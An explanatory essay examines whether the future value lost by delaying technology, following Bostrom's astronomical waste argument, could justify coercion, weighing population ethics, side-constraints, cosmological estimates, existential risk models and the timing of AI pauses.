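# Does the future value lost by delaying technology justify coercion?

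## What does the argument from delayed technology claim?

The argument from delayed technology claims that the value lost by delaying a technology could be large enough to justify coercion, that is, forcing people, firms or states to follow a common plan. If some future technology would let many more people live good lives, then every year without it is a year without those lives. Philosophers call this loss the opportunity cost of delay. The contested step is the inference that a large enough loss would justify coercion.

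In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supposes that about ten billion people could live around an average star once humanity has the means to settle there. If each of them lives for a century and settlement starts ten years late, the delay loses 100 billion years of life, or a billion whole lives. If a government could win those ten years back by conscripting engineers and imprisoning the ones who refuse, a billion lives would seem to far outweigh a few thousand prison terms. Most people would still hesitate. Whether they are mistaken depends on which of four premises they doubt.

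1. **Size.** Delay forgoes a vast amount of expected value.
2. **Moral weight.** That value gives us strong reasons to act, even if nobody is deprived of it.
3. **Effect.** Coercion would raise expected value, once we count all of its costs.
4. **Permission.** Reasons that strong override the ordinary objection to coercing people.

If all four premises hold, the coercion is justified. Bostrom argues for Size and, on utilitarian grounds, for Moral weight. His most cautious estimate is that each second of delay loses ten trillion potential lives across our galactic supercluster. He does not propose coercion, and Effect and Permission need separate support. Permission also depends on Size and Moral weight, because they determine how strong the reasons in "reasons that strong" are.

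### The value at stake

The amount of future value at stake is an *expected* value because nobody knows how the future will go. The expected value of an option is the average of the values it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They count future people the same way. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion.

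On those numbers, the whole estimate comes from a future that almost certainly won't happen. Ordinary scepticism about space settlement therefore does less damage to Size than one might think, because a sceptic can cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand and still face an enormous number. A separate question is whether a sensible person should let small chances of huge benefits determine her decisions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, count this concern among the most plausible ways for their own argument to fail.

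Bostrom points out that delaying technology also loses value on views that prize friendship, character or beauty rather than just pleasure, as long as those views add up the good across people and don't heavily discount it just because it comes later.

It is also hard to say how much moral weight the loss has, because in the case of the star, the billion people who miss out never exist. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with creating people, offers two broad responses. On the total view, other things equal, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, and the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist counts in full. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how an outcome affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Greaves and colleagues sum up this attitude as caring about making lives good and not about making good lives. If a couple is deciding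 whether to have a child who would be happy, the total view counts the child's happiness as a point in favour, while the person-affecting view counts only the effects on the couple and everybody else.

Someone with that attitude can accept every figure in Size without being moved by it. She may still dislike delay, since a technology might arrive too late to cure people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026) examines that concern in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. But it is a separate concern, involving about eight billion people instead of trillions upon trillions.

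### From what is better to what anyone may do

If Size, Moral weight and Effect are all true, they establish that coercion has the better prospects, but not that anyone may coerce. Greaves and MacAskill call claims about which outcomes or prospects are better "axiological", and claims about what someone ought to do or may do "deontic".

An act can have the best consequences without being morally required. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Wading in would have the best consequences, because her joy would outweigh the damage to his clothes, but one may well think that he does nothing wrong by refusing. If the child herself is drowning, he must go in. Greaves and colleagues conclude that we must do what is best when it is much better than the alternatives and requires little extra sacrifice from us.

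The pond case does less to justify coercion than it seems to, because it is about what a person must give up himself. Coercion is more like forcing a second passer-by into the water at gunpoint. The objection to that is a side-constraint, a moral limit on how we may treat people even for the sake of a better outcome. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, borrows a pair of railway cases to illustrate this limit. You ought to divert a train away from five people even though it will then kill one, but you ought not to save the five by pushing a bystander into the train's path, even if she would survive with dreadful injuries.

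A related distinction separates doing harm from merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* observes that if this distinction makes no moral difference, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when doing so minimises total deaths in a war. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, deny that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents think it is. A government that imprisons its engineers harms them, while one that leaves them alone only allows a technology to come late. Anyone who takes the distinction seriously will therefore not decide between these policies simply by weighing a billion unlived lives against the prison terms.

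So Permission needs a principle of its own. One candidate is the Stakes Principle, on which constraints become insignificant once enough value is at stake. Mogensen formulates it in order to reject it. Greaves and MacAskill defend a narrower version, which covers only choices that involve "no serious side-constraints", such as where to give money or which career to follow. They add in a footnote that they do not think the long-term good justifies atrocities. Their argument from a vast future to present duties therefore leaves Permission unsupported, but does not refute it. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* notes that moderate deontologists let even the most serious side-constraints give way in some circumstances.

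### Grades of coercion

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, like much of the literature, takes as its agreed example of coercion a gunman who demands a passer-by's wallet. The gunman threatens to make the passer-by worse off for refusing. An offer is usually thought to be different because it proposes to make someone better off for complying. By that test, a research grant does not coerce the laboratory that accepts it, though the state may well have coerced the taxpayers who funded it.

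Coercion means securing compliance by force or by a credible threat of a penalty. This covers both a gunman's threats and tax collection, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the other. It therefore helps to distinguish grades of coercion, with an example of each for a state that wants a technology sooner and for one that wants it later.

| Grade | To speed a technology up | To slow it down |
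|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A levy on everyone to pay for research | A tax on the research itself |
| Licensing | Orders that make patent holders license their inventions to rivals | No development without a permit |
| Surveillance | Inspectors who check that firms meet their quotas | Monitoring of laboratories and equipment |
| Sanctions | Trade penalties for states that withhold materials | Trade penalties for states that refuse a ban |
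| Armed force | Conscription and seizure at gunpoint | Raids or strikes on facilities |

The order is rough, and even the top row relies on force, since a person who keeps refusing to pay a tax will eventually face a bailiff. But measures further down the table need much more support from the four premises. Most people already accept taxes for roads and schools, so defending a tax for research hardly requires the figure of ten trillion lives a second. The ordinary objections to measures near the bottom are severe, so the case for them depends almost entirely on the vast number of lives at stake.

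Effect also changes with the grade of force, because each grade should be compared with the best alternative that uses less force. If licensing would secure most of the benefit, the case for armed force rests only on the benefit that licensing would not secure. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about the French Revolution. They say France could have had liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror, and they think a less brutal option of that sort exists in almost all cases. But when the total benefit is astronomical, the remainder can be astronomical too, so under expected-value reasoning a very slight gain in the chance of success will seem to justify the next grade of force. Size and Moral weight set no limit on this escalation. Any limit would have to come from the harms that Effect counts or from a restriction on Permission.

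### Speeding up and slowing down

Many measures could be used to speed up technology or slow it down, but the current proposals in Bostrom's 2026 paper and the recent press are for slowing down artificial intelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan includes forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent, which is one of the milder forms of coercion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom reports that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

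The value lost by delaying a technology is the reason for a compulsory programme to speed it up, but it counts against an enforced ban. People who want a ban for the sake of the long future therefore need a different reason, namely that haste might destroy that future altogether.

Coercion to speed up a technology also targets different people from coercion to slow it down. A laboratory under a ban may be endangering everyone, whereas a conscripted engineer has endangered no one, and ordinary morality accepts coercion far more readily to stop a danger than to draft help. On the other hand, a state that imposes a ban causes delay, while a state that declines to conscript only allows it, so the state that imposes the ban has more to answer for if people die waiting. Neither kind of coercion is easier to justify in every respect. A single plan can also involve both speeding up and slowing down.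 Under many of the assumptions that Bostrom models, the best course for people now alive is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before deploying it in full.

### Late or never

The value lost when a technology arrives late differs from the value lost when it never arrives, though the two are easy to confuse. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that tracks how well things are going at each moment. A delay shifts the curve to the right, while an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, removes most of the remaining area.

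If the star resembles the Sun, it has about five billion years left. Never settling it would then lose about 500 million times as many years of habitation as settling it ten years late.

Even the loss from delay depends on an assumption, as Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows. Size assumes that humanity will end on a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out. In that case, moving all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, perhaps far higher, quality. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through an invention that soon kills everyone, then moving progress forward also brings the end forward, and humanity loses a year with nothing to replace it. The essay does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely.

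The phrase "astronomical waste" has been used for both the value lost through delay and the value lost through extinction, which blurs the difference between them. Bostrom's subtitle ties the phrase to delay, and EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, defines it the same way. The entry also cites writers who use it for extinction, such as Carl Shulman, who applies it to an asteroid that wipes out humanity. It suggests "astronomical stakes" for that meaning. Treating the value of the whole future as the loss from delay overstates that loss enormously. By the entry's rough estimate, a decade of delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth of it in expectation.

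Supporters of a temporary ban may make the opposite mistake by counting only the years of delay they intend. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, in which case everything the technology might have brought would be lost, not just delayed.

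## How much value does a delay forgo?

A temporary delay loses the difference in value between a future that starts on time and one that starts late. Bostrom calculates this loss for both simulated and biological people. The figure of ten trillion lives a second is the smaller result.

### Two counts of lost lives

Both counts start from the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, and Bostrom thinks simulating convincing surroundings for it would take little more. Together, the computers could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

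In the biological count, ten billion people live around each star instead of the computers. That gives 10²³ people alive at a time, and each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ lives.

These inputs vary widely in quality. The number of stars is ordinary astronomy. The 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript about giant computers built around stars, and it assumes a molecular nanotechnology that nobody has. An error of a factor of a thousand in either computing figure would hardly matter, because the answer has 29 zeros. Whether a simulated mind would experience anything matters far more, because if it wouldn't, the first count falls to zero. The biological count avoids that problem, but Bostrom simply assumes its ten billion people per star.

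Both counts also assume that someone will settle space. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that even starting to settle the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a star-spanning civilisation, which humanity is not yet.

Bostrom rejects a larger estimate by another writer, who derived a loss of 10⁴⁶ lives a century from the rate at which entropy increases. That estimate assumes a civilisation could use all of the lost order. Bostrom objects that no known technology comes close to doing this, so the assumption is a poor basis for a lower bound.

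To get from lives to value, he assumes that the lives would be worth living, as most people think typical lives already are. He also needs the two conditions already mentioned, that value adds up across people and does not shrink merely because it comes later. He says both can be relaxed somewhat without changing the conclusion, though how far matters.

### A billionth of the total

Ten trillion lives a second is hard to judge without knowing the total. Each year of delay loses 10²¹ lives on the biological count. If the supercluster then stayed full for a billion years, it would support 10³⁰ lives altogether, so a one-year delay would lose one billionth of them.

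Whether the absolute number of lives or the share of the total matters depends on the comparison. On the total view, 10²¹ lives are worth the same whether or not 10³⁰ others follow, so a defender of coercion weighing the delay against a few thousand prison terms can fairly use the absolute number. The share matters when both sides of the comparison affect the whole future. Suppose a compulsory programme brings settlement forward by ten years, which gains a hundred-millionth of the total. If the programme also left behind a slightly more brutal civilisation, in which lives were worse by more than one part in a hundred million, it would lose more than it gained. Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed for the same reason.

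### What runs out in the meantime

Bostrom argues that delay loses value because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses their light. If the fuel kept perfectly, a civilisation that began to use it a year late could also finish a year late and use the same amount in total.

Starlight may be a small part of the available energy, though. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilisation could capture that energy, all the starlight ever wasted would be less than 2% of what it could have drawn from the stars. If the engineering proves impossible, wasted starlight would be a larger share of the usable energy.

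The reach lost to a delay is harder to recover. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies not bound to ours by gravity will eventually be too far away for anything we send to reach them. Ord estimates that we can still affect about 20 billion galaxies, within a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and that about three of them become unreachable each year. The table lists his rates alongside Bostrom's biological count.

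| Delay | Lives lost in the Virgo Supercluster | Share of a billion-year future | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10²¹ | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 10²⁹ | 10% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 10³⁰ | all of it | 20% |

A billion-year delay would lose a fifth of the galaxies we could reach but, given the right engineering, less than a fiftieth of the energy in the stars. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay loses about the same proportion of them at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

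In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) thinks the relative loss is what matters, and it is tiny. The absolute loss is larger than Bostrom's. On Ord's lowest count, three galaxies contain at least 150 billion stars. If each star supported ten billion people for a billion years, that would be about 10²⁸ lives, roughly ten million times the yearly loss from Bostrom's supercluster.

The galaxies that move out of our reach each year are the most remote ones. Even a ship travelling at the speed of light would need more than 100 billion years to reach the outermost 1%, and its crew could never report back. How much this loss matters depends on what one values. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on civilisations that wait for the universe to cool, points out that a civilisation which values contact between its parts has little to gain from expanding beyond the largest cluster of galaxies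 it can reach. Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, notes that a rich cluster contains as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways, and that gravity holds it together as the universe expands. Its fuel could keep a civilisation warm for up to ten trillion years. Anyone content with one cluster could therefore wait a million years and lose almost nothing.

Waiting might even help a civilisation of simulated minds. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit falls with the temperature. In about 500 billion years the background radiation of the universe will be a trillionth as warm as it is now, so the same fuel could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since there may be no hardware that works at such temperatures, and he notes that other researchers have questioned the idea. If it is even roughly right, such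 a civilisation ought to save most of its fuel for later, and Bostrom's count of 10²⁹ lives a second greatly overstates what it would lose by waiting.

### The slice at each end of the curve

The contrast between fuel that keeps and fuel that burns away is a case of something more general, which *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* expresses mathematically. Let v(t) be the value that humanity produces per year at time t, with t = 0 today and t = τ at humanity's end. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

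V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

Now bring all progress forward by a short time δ. The curve moves to the left, and humanity skips the first slice of it, which has an area of about v(0) × δ. If the end date stays where it was, a new slice appears at the far end, with an area of about v(τ) × δ. Everything in between happens earlier but is otherwise the same. The gain is therefore

(v(τ) − v(0)) × δ if the end date is fixed, and

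−v(0) × δ if the end moves forward too.

Suppose humanity produces one unit of value a year today and will produce a thousand a year at the end. Bringing progress forward by a year then gains 999 units if the end date is fixed, but loses one if the end also comes a year earlier. A year's delay would instead lose 999 units or gain one. Forethought compares bringing progress forward when the end date moves too to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

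Neither formula includes the length of the future. With a fixed end date, a year's delay loses the same amount of value whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, as long as the final level is the same. Bostrom's loss is so large because his supercluster still has 10²³ people at the end. If humanity had shrunk to its present size and returned to its present quality of life by then, shifting the curve would by itself lose nothing, and a delay would matter only for the fuel and galaxies it wasted.

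Forethought's examples of fixed ends are the death of the Sun, an asteroid and a supervolcano. Progress could instead bring the end forward through nuclear war, the premature exhaustion of resources, or a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. Under expected-value reasoning, uncertainty about which kind of end humanity will meet weakens the case for advancing progress less than a sceptic might hope. Even if the chance of a fixed end is only 1%, advancing progress by a year in the example gains 1% of a thousand units and loses one, for a net gain of nine. With Bostrom's figures, in which the final population is ten trillion times today's, a far smaller chance would be enough for a net gain. The size of the loss from delay then depends on an improbable kind of ending as well as an improbable future.

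### Discounting and diminishing returns

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. Some reasons for this apply only to money, which can earn interest and matters less to people as they grow richer. The contested reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* rejects pure time preference, as most moral philosophers do, and cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

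Delay can still lose a huge amount of value for someone who discounts the future. At a rate of 1% a year, postponing settlement of the supercluster by one year loses the equivalent of about 4 × 10¹⁶ present lives if settlement is due in a thousand years, but less than one if it is due in five thousand. Bostrom is right that his argument can survive some discounting, but only if settlement is due fairly soon. The receding galaxies, which nobody could reach for billions of years, would count for effectively nothing at any ordinary rate.

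Diminishing returns to population can reduce the estimated loss from delay even more, and they do so immediately. If the value of a population were proportional to the number of zeros in its size, 10²³ people would be worth 2.3 times as much as 10¹⁰ people, instead of ten trillion times as much. The loss from a year's delay would then be bad but not astronomical, about the same as losing 1.3 years of the present world.

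Bostrom replies that it is enough for one significant part of the good to add up without such limits. Diversity might be subject to diminishing returns, for example, while happiness is not. If a hundredth of the value of today's world lay in things that grow in proportion to population, filling the supercluster would still multiply the world's total value about a hundred billion times. So the objector has to claim that everything good about extra lives runs into diminishing returns. That position is consistent but uncomfortable, because it implies that one more planet full of happy people would be worth almost nothing in a crowded galaxy.

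She would also have to account for the quality of future lives. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* observes that our best experiences are far better than our average ones, so future lives could be much better than ours. A delay would then forgo some value on her view too, even if the number of future lives hardly counted, but the loss would approach Bostrom's figures only under much stronger assumptions about happiness.

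### Persistent danger

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view and ordinary expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, and still concludes that the future may be worth far less than people suppose. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a simple model. Every century has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is the sum of the centuries, each weighted by the chance that humanity survives it:

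V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% a century, the weights are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4, so the expected future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

Thorstad supports his choice of 20% by citing Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 2008 conference of specialists whose median estimate for human extinction by that date was 19%. People who accept such estimates often also talk about a future lasting billions of years, but the formula shows that it is hard to believe both. Growth in the value of each century raises the total only a little. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a future with a 20% risk is worth 20 of our centuries. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 180.

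A high risk reduces the total value a delay forgoes but increases the share of the future's expected value that is lost. A one-year delay takes a negligible share of a future lasting a billion years, but a quarter of one per cent of a future expected to last four hundred.

How far the absolute loss falls depends again on when settlement would begin. Thorstad assumes gradual growth, whereas Bostrom's settlement multiplies the population ten trillion times. Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century whatever anyone does. Humanity then has an 11% chance of surviving for a thousand years, so if settlement would begin a thousand years from now, a year's delay still loses about 10²⁰ lives in expectation. If settlement is twenty thousand years away, the expected loss is about forty lives. Persistent danger therefore refutes Size only for someone who thinks settlement is many thousands of years away.

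Thorstad mainly argues against the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his simple model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing the risk altogether is worth one century. He allows one promising way to defend the idea, the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that we are living through a dangerous period after which the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. If the danger lasts for two centuries at 20% and then falls to 0.1%, the future is worth about 640 centuries by his formula. If it lasts for fifty centuries, the value is back to four centuries.

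Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. Humanity might grow wiser, for instance by uniting to protect everyone's future instead of each nation's own. But he answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to them, and the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. Richer societies might also spend more on safety, but he thinks that the worst risks come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

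Settling other stars might end the danger. Ord points out that a civilisation spread across many stars could survive disasters that would destroy a civilisation on a single planet, although war or ideology could still spread between settlements in contact. If settlement makes humanity safe, and nothing else will, each year of delay adds another year of exposure. At 20% a century, the risk is about 0.2% a year, and 0.2% of a billion-year future is worth two million times as much as the year itself. This favours speed only if the technology needed for settlement is not also the source of the danger.

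## Is the loss a reason for haste or for safety?

Anyone who accepts the total view and the figures so far has a reason to want technology sooner, but a much stronger reason to want it to arrive at all. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and he concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. The value lost through delay therefore rarely gives them a good reason to force faster development, though they may have reason to force people to slow down for safety.

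### Ten million years for a percentage point

The figure comes from comparing two lengths of time. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Suppose that a settled future would produce the same value v in each of the next T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting there. The expected value of the future is then p × T × v. A precaution that raises the probability by Δp but delays settlement by d years changes it to (p + Δp) × (T − d) × v. That is an improvement as long as

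d < T × Δp / (p + Δp)

If T is a billion years and the precaution raises the probability from 99% to 100%, it is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If it raises the probability from 50% to 51%, it is worth a delay of almost 20 million years, because the years lost to the delay might never have happened anyway.

The value of each year, v, cancels out. Having ten trillion lives at stake every second makes delay and catastrophe worse in the same proportion, so the number of lives doesn't help us decide which to worry about more, but the length of the future does. If humanity can expect only another four centuries, as in Thorstad's pessimistic model, a percentage point of risk is worth about four years of delay, and a ten-year ban might easily lose more value than it saves.

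With a billion years ahead, a year's delay loses about as much expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. The government that conscripts engineers to bring settlement forward by ten years therefore does more harm than good if its programme adds more than a millionth of a percentage point to existential risk. Hurried engineers might skip a test, for example, and nobody could rule out an increase in risk that small. By contrast, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of 10 million years, so a ten-year ban that achieves this gains about a million times what it loses. The comparison is very different for someone who cares only about people now alive, the group whose interests Bostrom considers in his 2026 paper, because they would die long before such a delay ended.

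### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turns the comparison into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. The rule applies even if humanity never settles space. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10¹⁶ future lives, and reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million of them.

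Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever we do, so the worst case is always that the world is about to end, and Bostrom jokes that maximin implies we should all start partying. He says maxipok is not absolute, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He offers it for decisions made out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. Someone who applied it to every decision would have to accept any coercion, however brutal, that lowered the risk even slightly.

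The rule can go wrong even as a guide to impersonal value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, we should choose the world government. Yet if a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

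The example is relevant to coercion because enforcing a worldwide ban might require something like a world government. If the future lasts a billion years, permanently losing 5% of its value is as bad as a delay of 50 million years. A supporter of the ban can therefore ignore the ten-year delay, but has to consider any permanent harm its enforcers might cause.

Bostrom's rule works best if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, because then almost the only way to improve our prospects is to make the good ones more likely. Forethought doubts that futures divide this way. A dictator with permanent control of the world could make it wonderful, terrible or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replies that most events with predictable, lasting bad effects would leave the future less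 than a tenth as good as it could have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already try to avoid. This answers the objection for the worst dictatorships, but not for the world government that makes the future 5% less valuable.

Rejecting maxipok doesn't revive the case for haste. Forethought suggests postponing some irreversible decisions to give people more time to think, for instance by temporarily banning claims on resources in space. The ban would directly delay settlement in order to improve the future, rather than to make humanity's survival more likely.

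### How long to wait

Even if delay itself loses so little value, other things can kill us while we wait for a dangerous technology to become perfectly safe. Writers on the subject distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, from transition risk, which comes from the step out of that condition. The yearly chance of nuclear war is a state risk. Switching on the first superintelligence would carry a transition risk, but a superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them from nuclear war and much else.

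Bostrom credits a minimalist model of this choice to Binder (2021). Let m be the background risk of extinction per year, and let R(t) be the chance that the technology destroys humanity if we deploy it after waiting t years. If it doesn't destroy humanity, the danger is over. The chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the deployment:

P(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − R(t))

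Waiting a little longer raises P(t) as long as

−R′(t) / (1 − R(t)) > m

Here −R′(t) is the rate at which the transition risk is falling. Dividing it by 1 − R(t) gives the proportional rate at which the chance of a successful deployment is rising. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once that rate falls to the background risk.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years. The best wait is about 38 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but only about 7 years if it is 1%.

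| Wait | Transition risk | Chance of success, background risk 0.1% a year | Chance of success, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 7 years | 12% | 87% | 82% |
| 38 years | 1.4% | 95% | 67% |
| 100 years | 0.02% | 90% | 37% |

If the background risk were above about 1.7% a year, it would be best not to wait at all. Guessing the background risk wrongly also lowers the chance of success. Compared with the best wait, waiting 38 years when the risk is really 1% a year lowers it by 15 percentage points, and waiting only 7 years when the risk is really 0.1% a year lowers it by 8 points.

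The model leaves out the value lost through delay, but adding it makes almost no difference. If the future lasts a billion years, counting this loss has the same effect as raising m by one in a billion. In the 0.1% case, that shortens the best wait of 38 years by about seven minutes. Anyone who wants to deploy much earlier needs to show that the background risk is high or that the transition risk is falling slowly.

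McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates both the risk of deploying superintelligent AI and the risk of waiting. He guesses that superintelligent AI would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if it had arrived in 2022, and that each year of safety research removes about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a risk of only about 0.0001% a year, so they are hardly a reason to hurry. Human-made dangers are a stronger reason. Ord's estimates for this century, one in six for all existential risk and one in ten for AI alone, leave roughly 7% for everything else, or 0.07% a year. On these numbers, waiting would reduce the total risk for the full fifty years that McAleese thinks safety research might need. But he calls his figures very uncertain, and different ones could reverse the result. If safety research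 removed only a fortieth of a percentage point a year, it would be better to deploy at once despite the 50% risk.

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they might not agree on when to deploy. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and so use a higher m. If it puts its own risk at 1% a year while humanity's is 0.1%, it will deploy after 7 years instead of 38 and expose everyone to a transition risk of more than 12%. Under these assumptions, the government deploys too early for humanity but judges its own interests correctly, so better information alone would not persuade it to wait.

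### Pauses that buy nothing, or never end

A delay makes a technology safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety. If R(t) stays constant, waiting just exposes humanity to more background risk. A ban can even be self-defeating if it stops people from working with a technology closely enough to learn how to control it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when AI developers should stop to do safety research. In one example, a developer with a 12-month lead over its rivals uses the whole lead for a pause and moves its research computers to safety work. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as it would if safety kept its usual share of research. Pausing later could be better still, though it leaves the earlier stages of development unprotected. The paper concludes that postponing the pause is worthwhile only if stronger models make the research more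 productive and early findings would have gone out of date. A law that imposed a year's pause without regard to its timing or the work done during it could miss most of this gain in safety knowledge.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology to anywhere near the feasible limit. He thinks the pace of modern technological change makes a permanent plateau look less imminent, but says a stable global regime could cause one by blocking further progress. Humanity might live comfortably under such a regime, but the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth over a billion years are a hundred-trillionth of the 10³⁰ that could fill the supercluster in that time.

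Maxipok therefore sometimes counts against a ban. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of an OK outcome, and a ten-year ban would raise it to 81% if governments lifted the ban on time. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that they never lift it, the ban lowers the overall chance of an OK outcome. Tougher enforcement may make this trade-off worse, since the inspectors and armies that enforce the ban could also stop people from ending it.

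### Growing out of danger

Some economists think that humanity could reduce its total risk by growing faster. In his first paper on the subject, Aschenbrenner suggests that we are in a "time of perils" because we are advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but get us through the dangerous period sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a simple version of this idea. They plot the risk of catastrophe at each moment. If the area under the whole curve is X, humanity's chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). If the risk depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of catastrophe during that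 stage is about 18% if it lasts a century and about 10% if it lasts fifty years.

Stopping technological development altogether would eventually lead to catastrophe in this model, because even a small yearly risk does so if it continues for ever. Reversing development would hardly help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

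Faster growth saves humanity only if the risk eventually falls towards zero. The economists suggest it might, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their wealth matters more. A sensible government would therefore spend a growing share of its resources on safety. The risk would rise while society was poor and fall once it was rich, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve.

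In their illustration, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Leaping ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. But the example shows what a good argument for haste would look like on the total view. If the future lasts a billion years, the extra safety is worth about a million times as much as the ten years gained.

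The result holds only if the satisfaction people get from extra consumption falls quickly enough as they grow richer, and if safety spending can outpace the dangers of new technology. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner correctly say that faster growth cannot then make catastrophe more likely, but it can still make it come sooner. A society that stayed at a low level of technology might last far longer, and on the total view those extra centuries add value.

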